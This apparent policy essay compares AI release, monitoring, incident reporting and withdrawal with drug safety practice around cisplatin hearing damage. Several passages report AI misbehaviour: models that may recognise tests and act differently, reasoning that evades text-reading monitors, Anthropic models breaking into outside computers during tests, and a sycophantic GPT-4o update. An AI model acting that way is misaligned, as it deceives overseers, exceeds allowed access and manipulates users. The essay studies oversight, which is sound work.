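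Nobody has properly measured how much disability the monitoring prevents. Lacey and colleagues acknowledge the lack of data, and one of the cancer specialists they surveyed cited this as an obstacle to testing. The case for monitoring rests mostly on the fact that the damage spreads from high pitches to lower ones. This is a reasonable argument, but doctors once had a reasonable argument for kanamycin too, so it doesn't remove the need to measure whether monitoring works.

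### How often hospitals test

Most patients in the available studies did not get the recommended tests. Santucci and colleagues counted the tests given at a California hospital, where they also found that few patients had a documented warning about hearing loss. Lacey and colleagues counted tests at the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans, and *Standardizing ototoxicity monitoring for children treated with cisplatin* gives figures for children.

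| Patients | Number | Hearing tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on cisplatin, California | 379 | 24.3% had a baseline test ordered, 4.5% had one ordered during treatment, and none had the full set | Santucci and colleagues |
| US veterans on platinum drugs | 30,643 | 7.6% saw an audiologist within a year of starting treatment | Lacey and colleagues |
| Adults with head and neck cancer, St Louis | 294 | 75% had at least one test, 20% more than one | Lacey and colleagues |
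| Children on platinum drugs or radiation to the head | 185 | 43% had tests before, during and at the end of treatment | *Standardizing ototoxicity monitoring for children treated with cisplatin* |

Detecting a change in hearing takes at least two tests, but only 843 of the 8,702 veterans on cisplatin, about 10%, saw an audiologist more than once. In the survey by Lacey and colleagues, 73% of cancer specialists said they would consider changing the drug for a patient with hearing damage. Even if all 843 had hearing damage and 73% of them switched drugs, monitoring would have led to a switch for about 7% of veterans on cisplatin.

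The specialists did not know how little monitoring was done. Of the 28 who answered the question, 19 thought that patients on cisplatin typically had their hearing monitored. Only 36 of the 93 people contacted took part, and those who care about hearing were probably more likely to reply, so other departments may be doing even worse. At the University of Pittsburgh, 97% of 120 oncologists said they discuss the risk to hearing with every patient before cisplatin, but only 18% routinely ordered a baseline hearing test.

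Testing only when a patient complains, as many specialists prefer, misses people with hearing loss. In a clinic for cancer survivors, 72% of 1,176 patients failed a hearing screen at one or more pitches, and only about half of those who failed had reported any difficulty. Complaints did not reliably lead to a test either. Of the 91 patients in California who complained of hearing loss or tinnitus during treatment, doctors referred 15 for a test and changed the treatment of 25, so they changed treatment for at least ten patients without ordering a test in response to the complaint. Twelve patients with complaints had a test a month after treatment, but four of them had no baseline to compare it with.

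The obstacles to monitoring are mostly practical: long waits for an audiologist, too few staff, and confusion over who should order the test. Bringing the test to the patient seems to help. *Early Detection of Ototoxicity Using Serial Mobile Audiometry, Otoacoustic Emissions Testing* reports a study in which staff tested 23 young patients with portable equipment in the cancer clinic. On average, the patients completed 86.5% of the planned hearing tests, and 18 of the 23 had signs of damage by the end. This small study of willing volunteers shows that testing in the clinic is possible, but not that an ordinary clinic would keep it up.

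Many patients get cisplatin with almost no monitoring, so the comparison with medicine sets AI companies a lower standard than it first seems to. A defender of release can fairly point this out, but audiologists have been trying to correct the lack of monitoring for three decades, and nobody offers it as a reason why cisplatin is acceptable.

### Testing a model before release

AI developers also take measurements before release, but of the model rather than the people who will use it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated two of Anthropic's models in 2026 to see how much AI research they could do on their own.

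In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR did not have enough hard tasks ready to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on the overall trend and a little extra information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

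When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Tests like these can give a developer a baseline for a model. The developer can put the same questions to each new version and see whether it states more falsehoods than the last. The tests provide no baseline for users. A companion bot's maker could ask new users how lonely they are and ask again after three months, much as Fang and colleagues did in their four-week trial of ChatGPT. Without the first answer, the company cannot tell whether a user was already desperate or became desperate while talking to the bot.

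One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

### What companies watch in use

After releasing a model, a company can check users' conversations with it for signs of trouble. For example, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

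These are large numbers of people in trouble, but without a baseline they do not measure the rate of harm, since some would have been suicidal anyway and ChatGPT may have helped others. OpenAI would also need a threshold for damage, like the 20-decibel change used for hearing. No agreed threshold seems to exist for chatbots.

Asking users would fill part of the gap. Anthropic has a group that studies how its Claude models affect people's wellbeing and relationships. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a project in which nearly 81,000 users told the company how they use AI, what they hope for from it and what they fear. But these users chose to answer, and someone whom a chatbot has led into psychosis may be among the least likely to do so.

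Companies also monitor the models' behavior, especially when a model works for hours as an agent with little supervision. They usually do this by reading what the model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this method may be getting less effective. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A monitor that reads only the text can therefore miss a problem, as an ordinary hearing test misses damage at the highest pitches.

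According to Lindsey's statement of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, has responded by turning from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that should improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A hospital would probably use a test at such an early stage to supplement the audiogram, not replace it.

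### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it covers three catastrophic threats: models in high-stakes settings pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. These threats do not include harm to suicidal users, sexual deepfakes or false medical answers, so Anthropic's most elaborate public risk assessment mainly concerns harms that nobody has yet suffered.

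In October, METR reviewed the part on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

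A doctor might tell a patient that their hearing is probably fine because they have had very little of the drug so far, rather than because a reliable test showed it. That reassurance stops being justified as the dose rises. Anthropic's reassurance about its models similarly rests on their limited capabilities rather than on reliable tests, so it stops being justified as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, a power that a maker of cisplatin does not have over a patient's hearing test. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

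METR got much more data for its next review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Like ASHA's 20 decibels, such a threshold is meant to give notice before serious harm occurs. But Anthropic writes its own thresholds, and the August report lists a change to this one since the previous report. There may have been good reasons for the change, since nobody has much experience of where to set the threshold, but it makes results harder to compare over time.

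In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside checking can yet do what people want from it. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Audiologists have an agreed unit for measuring hearing, the decibel, even though they disagree about thresholds.

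### Incident reports

When monitoring fails, the next source of information is incident reports, which the law now requires some AI developers to submit.

| Law | What developers must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days |
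| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | A state office for AI oversight | 72 hours |

The EU's definition is the broadest of these in that it includes deaths that an AI system led to only indirectly. Under the Code of Practice, a company has ten days to report a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A separate article covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, once the duties for those systems apply.

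If a teenager kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, the company might have to report the death in the EU, provided it accepts that the chatbot contributed. It probably would not have to under SB 53, because that law mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A single death counts only in special cases, such as when a developer loses control of a model.

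As passed in 2025, California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, required operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027, how often they had referred users to a crisis service. That count would show how often the safeguard was used, but not how many of those users came to harm.

The consequences of a report also vary. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and, since August 2026, order restrictions. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. It collects the reports and, starting in 2027, publishes an anonymised summary each year, while the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report. An audiologist's report goes to a doctor who can change the next dose, but a developer's report in California goes to the state, which leaves the decision about the model to the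 developer.

Public disclosure can prompt action that the law does not require. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. In September, the US Senate also held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discussed an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

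All these reporting duties are limited by what the developer knows. When a patient goes deaf, the doctor knows which drug the patient took. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online may never learn which model made it, and the model's developer may never hear of her. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker is in much the same position. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical incidents, but they would first have to know that an AI model was involved.

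### The records that AI use leaves behind

Defenders of release can fairly point out that harm from AI is in some ways easier to monitor than hearing loss. Nobody can see into a patient's cochlea between tests, and if the hospital skips the baseline test, it can't go back and do it later. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can record every request and answer, then search the record months later for a problem nobody had thought of at the time.

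*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. An outside firm had built the tests, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read and did, and announced three incidents on 30 July.

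The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No hospital could reconstruct a patient's hearing from seven months earlier in this way. But the incident went unnoticed for those seven months, even with the evidence in Anthropic's own files, and it came to light partly because an outside evaluator was due to see them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to permanently embed evaluators from several organisations in the company. They would have access like that of its own risk staff and the job of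 reporting incidents, which would make such discoveries depend less on luck.

Searching on this scale also produces many false alarms. If the second review had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, Anthropic's staff would have had to read 9,200 false reports to find four real incidents. Most of the transcripts came from tests and training. Searching customers' private conversations as thoroughly would raise a privacy objection that hearing tests do not, since a patient agrees to each test and knows what it measures.

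The logs are most useful when the harm is something the model did, such as breaking into a computer or altering a photograph to undress the person in it. They are less useful when the harm happens to somebody afterwards. A log shows the wrong dose that a chatbot gave a parent, but not whether the parent used it. If a lonely user stops writing, the log doesn't show whether they made friends, switched to another bot or died.

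Developers of open-weight models usually have no log of how people use them, because anyone can download a model and run it on a private computer. Someone who wants to make sexual deepfakes has a strong reason to do so.

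## Stopping a drug and withdrawing a model

When tests show that cisplatin or an aminoglycoside is damaging a patient's hearing, the doctor can lower the dose, switch to another drug or stop treatment. Laurell describes lowering the dose as a simple way to avoid further damage from cisplatin once hearing loss is severe, but says the effect on the tumour comes first. If the patient needs the full dose to be cured, the doctor will want a different drug that works equally well.

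### Switching from cisplatin to carboplatin

Carboplatin, a close relative of cisplatin, usually does less harm to the ear and is as effective against some cancers but not others. *Primary ovarian cancer chemotherapy* cites an analysis of 37 trials, with over 5,000 patients, that found carboplatin as effective as cisplatin against ovarian cancer. *Seminoma and dysgerminoma* reports a similar result for dysgerminoma, a rare ovarian tumour. Among 126 children and young adults in six trials, 96% survived with either drug.

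Carboplatin works less well than cisplatin against seminoma, a testicular cancer, once it has spread. *Metastatic seminoma treated with either single agent carboplatin or cisplatin-based combination chemotherapy* (Bokemeyer, Kollmannsberger and colleagues, 2004) combined the records of 361 men from a British and a German trial. The cancer returned in 29% of the men given carboplatin and 9% of those given cisplatin. About 12% of the first group and 8% of the second died, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths differed less than relapses probably because cisplatin could still cure many of the men whose cancer came back after carboplatin, though those men were then exposed to cisplatin's risk of hearing loss.

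The trials do not isolate the effect of switching from cisplatin to carboplatin, because the men on cisplatin also took one or two other cancer drugs and the men on carboplatin took no others. Even so, Bokemeyer and colleagues would consider giving carboplatin by itself only to the few men too ill to tolerate cisplatin.

Switching drugs can also come too late. *Early and Long-Term Ototoxicity Noted in Children Due to Platinum Compounds* describes six children whose doctors replaced cisplatin with carboplatin because their hearing had deteriorated. By the end of treatment, five of the six had the most severe grade of hearing loss.

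### Damage after the last dose

Stopping the drug does not remove what is already in the ear. Aminoglycosides stay in the hair cells for months, and Illamola and colleagues warn that they can make hearing worse after treatment ends. Cisplatin stays even longer. In the study of children on platinum drugs, 17 of 53 had hearing damage at the end of treatment and 31 had it five years later. Some of the later loss may have had other causes, but *Risk factors associated with cisplatin‐induced ototoxicity in Japanese patients with solid tumors* also links delayed loss to cisplatin that has built up in the cochlea.

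A doctor who waits for clear damage before stopping will therefore tend to stop too late. Furosemide, whose effect usually fades, is more forgiving.

### Taking a drug off the market

Sometimes the evidence justifies stopping a treatment for everyone. *A Medical Research Council randomized trial of single agent carboplatin* reports that the British seminoma trial closed after enrolling 130 of a planned 250 patients, on the advice of an independent committee that reviewed the data during the trial. By then, carboplatin had done worse than cisplatin in trials on a related cancer, and few new patients were joining.

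Either the regulator or the manufacturer can withdraw a drug already on sale, and in practice the manufacturer often does. According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the US government gained the power to remove drugs from sale in 1906 but did not review them before sale until the 1930s.

Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, worldwide on 30 September 2004. The drug had reached the US market in 1999. In a trial published in 2000, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and nobody could rule that out because the trial had no placebo group. A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people. In that trial, 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot. Merck withdrew the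 drug after the trial's outside safety board advised stopping the trial.

Merck withdrew the drug about four years after the first warning, mostly because the first trial had used the wrong comparison group. Exposure then ended quickly. Pharmacies stopped selling the drug, patients stopped taking it, and what they had already taken left their bodies within days.

### Rolling back a hosted model

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet can change the model for everyone at once or act more selectively. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the options as blocking certain users, limiting how much people can use the model, removing a feature, prohibiting a use, and shutting the model down. Limiting use resembles lowering a drug's dose, and shutting the model down resembles withdrawing the drug from the market.

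In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It had begun releasing the update on the 24th, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

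When OpenAI tested the update before release, the people who tried it liked it, and it did well on the standard tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. User approval was poor evidence because people tend to like being flattered. User ratings had also helped train the update, which probably made the flattery worse. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such problems even if users like the new version.

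The rollback was far quicker than any drug withdrawal could be, but the circumstances were favourable. The fault became obvious within days, the old version was still available, and nobody had had time to grow attached to the new one. A harm that built up over months, as hearing loss from cisplatin can, would not have been noticeable that soon. The rollback also could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people the model harmed.

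### Retiring a model that people depend on

OpenAI found it much harder to remove GPT-4o altogether. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Some protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Someone who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how many users felt this way.

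On its second attempt, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and did not give in to users who objected. It announced on 29 January 2026 that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). If that meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, it was still about 800,000 people. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some of them tried to build their own versions.

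The withdrawal was incomplete, however. On 17 February OpenAI also removed the later ChatGPT version from its service for software developers, but left them a version from November 2024 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI also did not present the retirement as a recall for harm, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a popular model had to be withdrawn for safety reasons.

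*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The harm that justifies removing the model would then also make it harder to remove. Doctors face a similar problem with patients who depend on opioids or sedatives, and they usually lower the dose gradually. Chatbot users could also be moved off a model gradually, with notice, a period of overlap and help switching to another model. OpenAI gave almost no notice in August and about two weeks in January.

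A company can also switch models only for the people who seem at risk. Wu reports that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This is the closest counterpart to moving one patient from cisplatin to carboplatin, except that a doctor would normally discuss the change with the patient first.

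Businesses need a substitute when a model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to arrange substitutes in advance and to exempt some safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, from certain limits. When Anthropic blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, most customers went without them for more than two weeks. A developer that expects such disruption may hesitate to act on a safety problem, particularly if its competitors will keep selling.

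### Open weights cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, stresses this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody is watching.

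The developer can take down its own download page and publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work, no matter how many times people use them. Recalled pills are easier to deal with, because pharmacies can return them and any left in bathroom cabinets eventually run out.

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The safety group SaferAI gave the model tasks involving cyberattacks and potentially dangerous biology, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Z.ai can add safeguards to the version it hosts, but it cannot impose them on people who run their own copies.

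### How soon rivals catch up

A company that can switch off its own model may still be unable to withdraw the model's capabilities, because another company may soon offer the same ones. If the second company publishes its model's weights, nobody can withdraw the capabilities.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* also lists a separate result for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with published questions from those with private ones.

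| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various abilities, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

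The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can train their models on published questions, deliberately or not. But even the longest estimate is under a year.

For vulnerability-finding models, the lag before open-weight models catch up is the time defenders have to prepare. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so with a lag of six or seven months, an equally capable open-weight model would be expected in October or November. AISI cautions that past gaps do not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. If they do follow the earlier pattern, defenders of open-source software had too little time, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in it still had no known fix in November.

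Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators regulate the molecule even more than the firm, so an order against a molecule can cover every manufacturer in the country. But two AI models can have the same dangerous ability without sharing any code or training data, so an order to withdraw one would not affect the other. Few failed drugs are worth stealing, whereas a thief who copied the weights of a withdrawn model could put it straight back into use.

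### Whether outsiders can repair open models

Defenders of open weights reply that openness also makes AI safer, because outsiders can find and repair faults. Good evidence supports part of this claim. AISI uses open weights in some safety research that would be impossible without them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack involving OpenAI, and that the French company Mistral has published a free filter that screens text and images. Closed models have faults too. Testers found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two of them, from xAI and Google.

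Open weights also protect people who depend on a model. If GPT-4o's users had held copies of it, nobody could have taken it away from them. Hospitals and researchers may also have good reason to want a model that its developer cannot change overnight. But once users hold copies, the developer also cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The reply is strongest when the person running the model is also the person it harms. If outsiders train an open model to state fewer falsehoods, most users will want the improved version. But people who make sexual deepfakes and criminals looking for software flaws have no reason to install a version that refuses to help them. They can keep using the copies they already have, even after someone finds a fault in the model.

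Open models may still help defenders repair other software, but attackers can learn from the repairs. In a report Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI also argues that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot.

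### Which releases can be ended

Trying a risky drug cautiously is reasonable partly because the doctor can stop giving it. Stopping an ototoxic drug is only a partial safeguard, because doses already given linger in the ear, but it keeps further doses from adding to them.

Hosted chatbots, including companion bots and models that produce false statements, meet the condition at least as well, provided the developer keeps a safer version ready and is willing to disappoint users who have grown attached to the old one. A hosted image generator meets it only in part, because the company can stop the model from making new deepfakes but can't remove those already circulating.

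A hosted model that finds vulnerabilities meets the condition as long as no rival offers the same ability without restrictions. That may last only months, so the developer cannot rely on being able to stop later.

Open weights fail the condition because a developer cannot withdraw them once they are published. Publishing them could still be defensible if equally capable open models were already available, since one more would add little danger. Otherwise, the developer needs good evidence before release that the harm will be acceptable even after users remove the safeguards. Hosting the model for several months first, while it can still be switched off, could provide some of that evidence. The trial would have to include tests without safeguards, because ordinary use of the hosted version would not reveal the harms that the safeguards prevent.

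## Prescribers, regulators and sellers

A developer that tests a model before publishing its weights usually judges the results itself. The maker of cisplatin, by contrast, needed a regulator's approval to sell it, and each patient still needs a doctor to prescribe it and a pharmacist to dispense it. Any of them can refuse, and the patient can sue if they are careless.

### The people between a drug and a patient

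The regulator decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms for people with a given condition, but only the prescriber meets the patient. A doctor needs a licence, can lose it, and owes each patient a duty of care. If a doctor deafens someone by giving them gentamicin for a cold, the fact that the drug was legally on sale is no defence.

US courts rely on this duty when they decide whom a drug company must warn. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the company generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor can interpret the warning in light of the patient's kidney function, genes and other medicines. An AI company has no equivalent of the doctor to warn, so its warnings go straight to the user, who may be 14 or in the middle of a psychotic episode.

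Pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions. Cisplatin and carboplatin have similar names, but a normal dose of carboplatin would be a massive overdose of cisplatin, and patients have died because somebody confused the two. A pharmacist who questions the dose can prevent that. For opioids and other controlled drugs, US pharmacists also share legal responsibility for making sure a prescription has a genuine medical purpose.

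Insurers can refuse to pay for a drug they think is useless. In a memo on a meeting of experts in drugs and AI, the AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as an important second line of defence when the regulator has not been rigorous enough. Courts are the last line of defence. A drug company remains liable after approval, but the institute warns that someone harmed by an AI system would find it hard to prove what caused the harm.

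Some of these people have a financial interest in the choice of drug. US cancer clinics buy the drugs they infuse, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays them the drug's average price plus a percentage, so clinics earn more from expensive drugs than from cheap ones. Cisplatin is old and cheap, so hardly anybody prescribes it for the money.

Most AI systems reach their users without anyone in the prescriber's role. A teenager using a companion bot, for example, deals directly with the company that sells it. But lawyers who check a chatbot's citations before filing them, and doctors who read its suggestions before acting on them, do something like a prescriber's job and can lose their licences for doing it badly.

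### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. A firm that only has to report its tests can stop testing once it is satisfied. If it needs permission, it has to satisfy the regulator, who is probably harder to please, so it tests more. It also has a reason to behave well afterwards, because it will need permission for its next product.

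This system works for drugs because certain conditions hold. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI models met those conditions, but they did not claim that AI never could. Some of their judgements now need revising.

A regulator first needs to know what the product is. Everyone who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI model changes when its developer updates it, a customer trains it further or someone connects it to new tools. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are one underlying system with different safeguards, and a regulator could reasonably count them as one product or two. The US government now has a category for such systems, the "covered frontier model", but officials use a classified test to decide which models belong in it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests officials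 could keep the test secret and still publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

The firms are easier to identify than the product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five developers at the frontier. Carpenter and Ezell thought that rising costs might keep the number small, or that cheaper methods might let many more in. The number has stayed small, though developers of open-weight models are within a year of the frontier. Many other companies build products on frontier models. Their choices also affect safety, but they often know too little about the underlying model to test it properly.

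The regulator also needs tests that measure the risk. Carpenter and Ezell considered the lack of such tests perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know how to detect it and what it leads to. Trials usually include enough patients to estimate how common it is. Nobody has such figures for the catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. In October, METR had doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that the problem remains.

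Known harms of AI systems can often be measured. Testers can count how often a model gets a medical question wrong, or how often an image generator fulfils a request to undress the person in a photograph. Researchers have already run trials on whether chatbots make adults lonelier. Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" target catastrophic risks, but the drug regulator's methods suit everyday harms much better.

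Drug testing also has to be visible to outsiders. A US company must register a new drug with the FDA before trying it on people. Hospitals and statisticians take part in the trials, and the regulator learns the results at roughly the same time as the company. An AI developer can test a model in private, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that a data centre's operator might notice them.

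There have been both progress and setbacks on this condition since 2024. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026, says that Trump administration officials told the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on the models it reviews.

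Finally, somebody has to be able to enforce the decision. The AI Now Institute traced the FDA's power to the requirement that a company get approval before marketing a drug to doctors, and found no equivalent requirement for AI. In June 2026 the US government used export controls as a makeshift substitute to force Fable 5 off the market. A government can therefore block a hosted model made in its own country, but it cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights.

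European countries used to approve drugs on weaker evidence than the United States, and over time they moved towards the American standard rather than the reverse. This is mildly reassuring for some people who fear that a country with strict rules will lose the industry to a laxer one. But a model's weights can cross a border in minutes, whereas a pill sold under lax rules abroad mostly stays there.

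### Applications and base models

The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style rules suit applications better than the base models they run on. An application has a purpose, so a regulator can ask whether it achieves that purpose and whom it harms. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a base model, because people will use it for thousands of things.

The British experiment in which people used chatbots to assess medical scenarios supports this view. A regulator who tested only the models would have seen excellent scores and missed that the application, here an ordinary person typing questions to the model, did no better than people's usual methods.

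The argument is weaker for models that find software vulnerabilities. The base model itself has that ability, and a criminal who uses it to attack hospitals will not submit an application for review. For dangers that come from the base model, the memo suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread through a whole system. It also recommends that developers document their base models, including the training data, so that others can evaluate what is built on them.

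No analogy is needed within medicine, because US law already treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agency asked the public how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, and noted that they may pose risks that older software does not. The paper is not binding, but the FDA can keep a device off the market.

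Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression has to deal with the FDA, but one that sells a friendly companion generally does not, even if depressed people use it for the same help and both products run on the same model. Drug regulation has a similar gap for nutritional supplements, which people take for their health although no regulator has approved them as medicines.

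### The 2026 dispute over an FDA for AI

The comparison with drugs was already part of US politics. Carpenter and Ezell quote Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who suggested an FDA-like system for AI at a congressional hearing in 2023. On 6 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, White House National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett described a possible executive order on models that create security risks. Companies would release these models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

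Hassett describes the FDA as stricter than it is. Nobody could have proved cisplatin safe. The agency instead judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms for a particular use, and since 1962 US law has also required evidence that the drug works.

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was far milder than Hassett's remark. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains its terms. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are covered. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and the model then goes first to "trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement.

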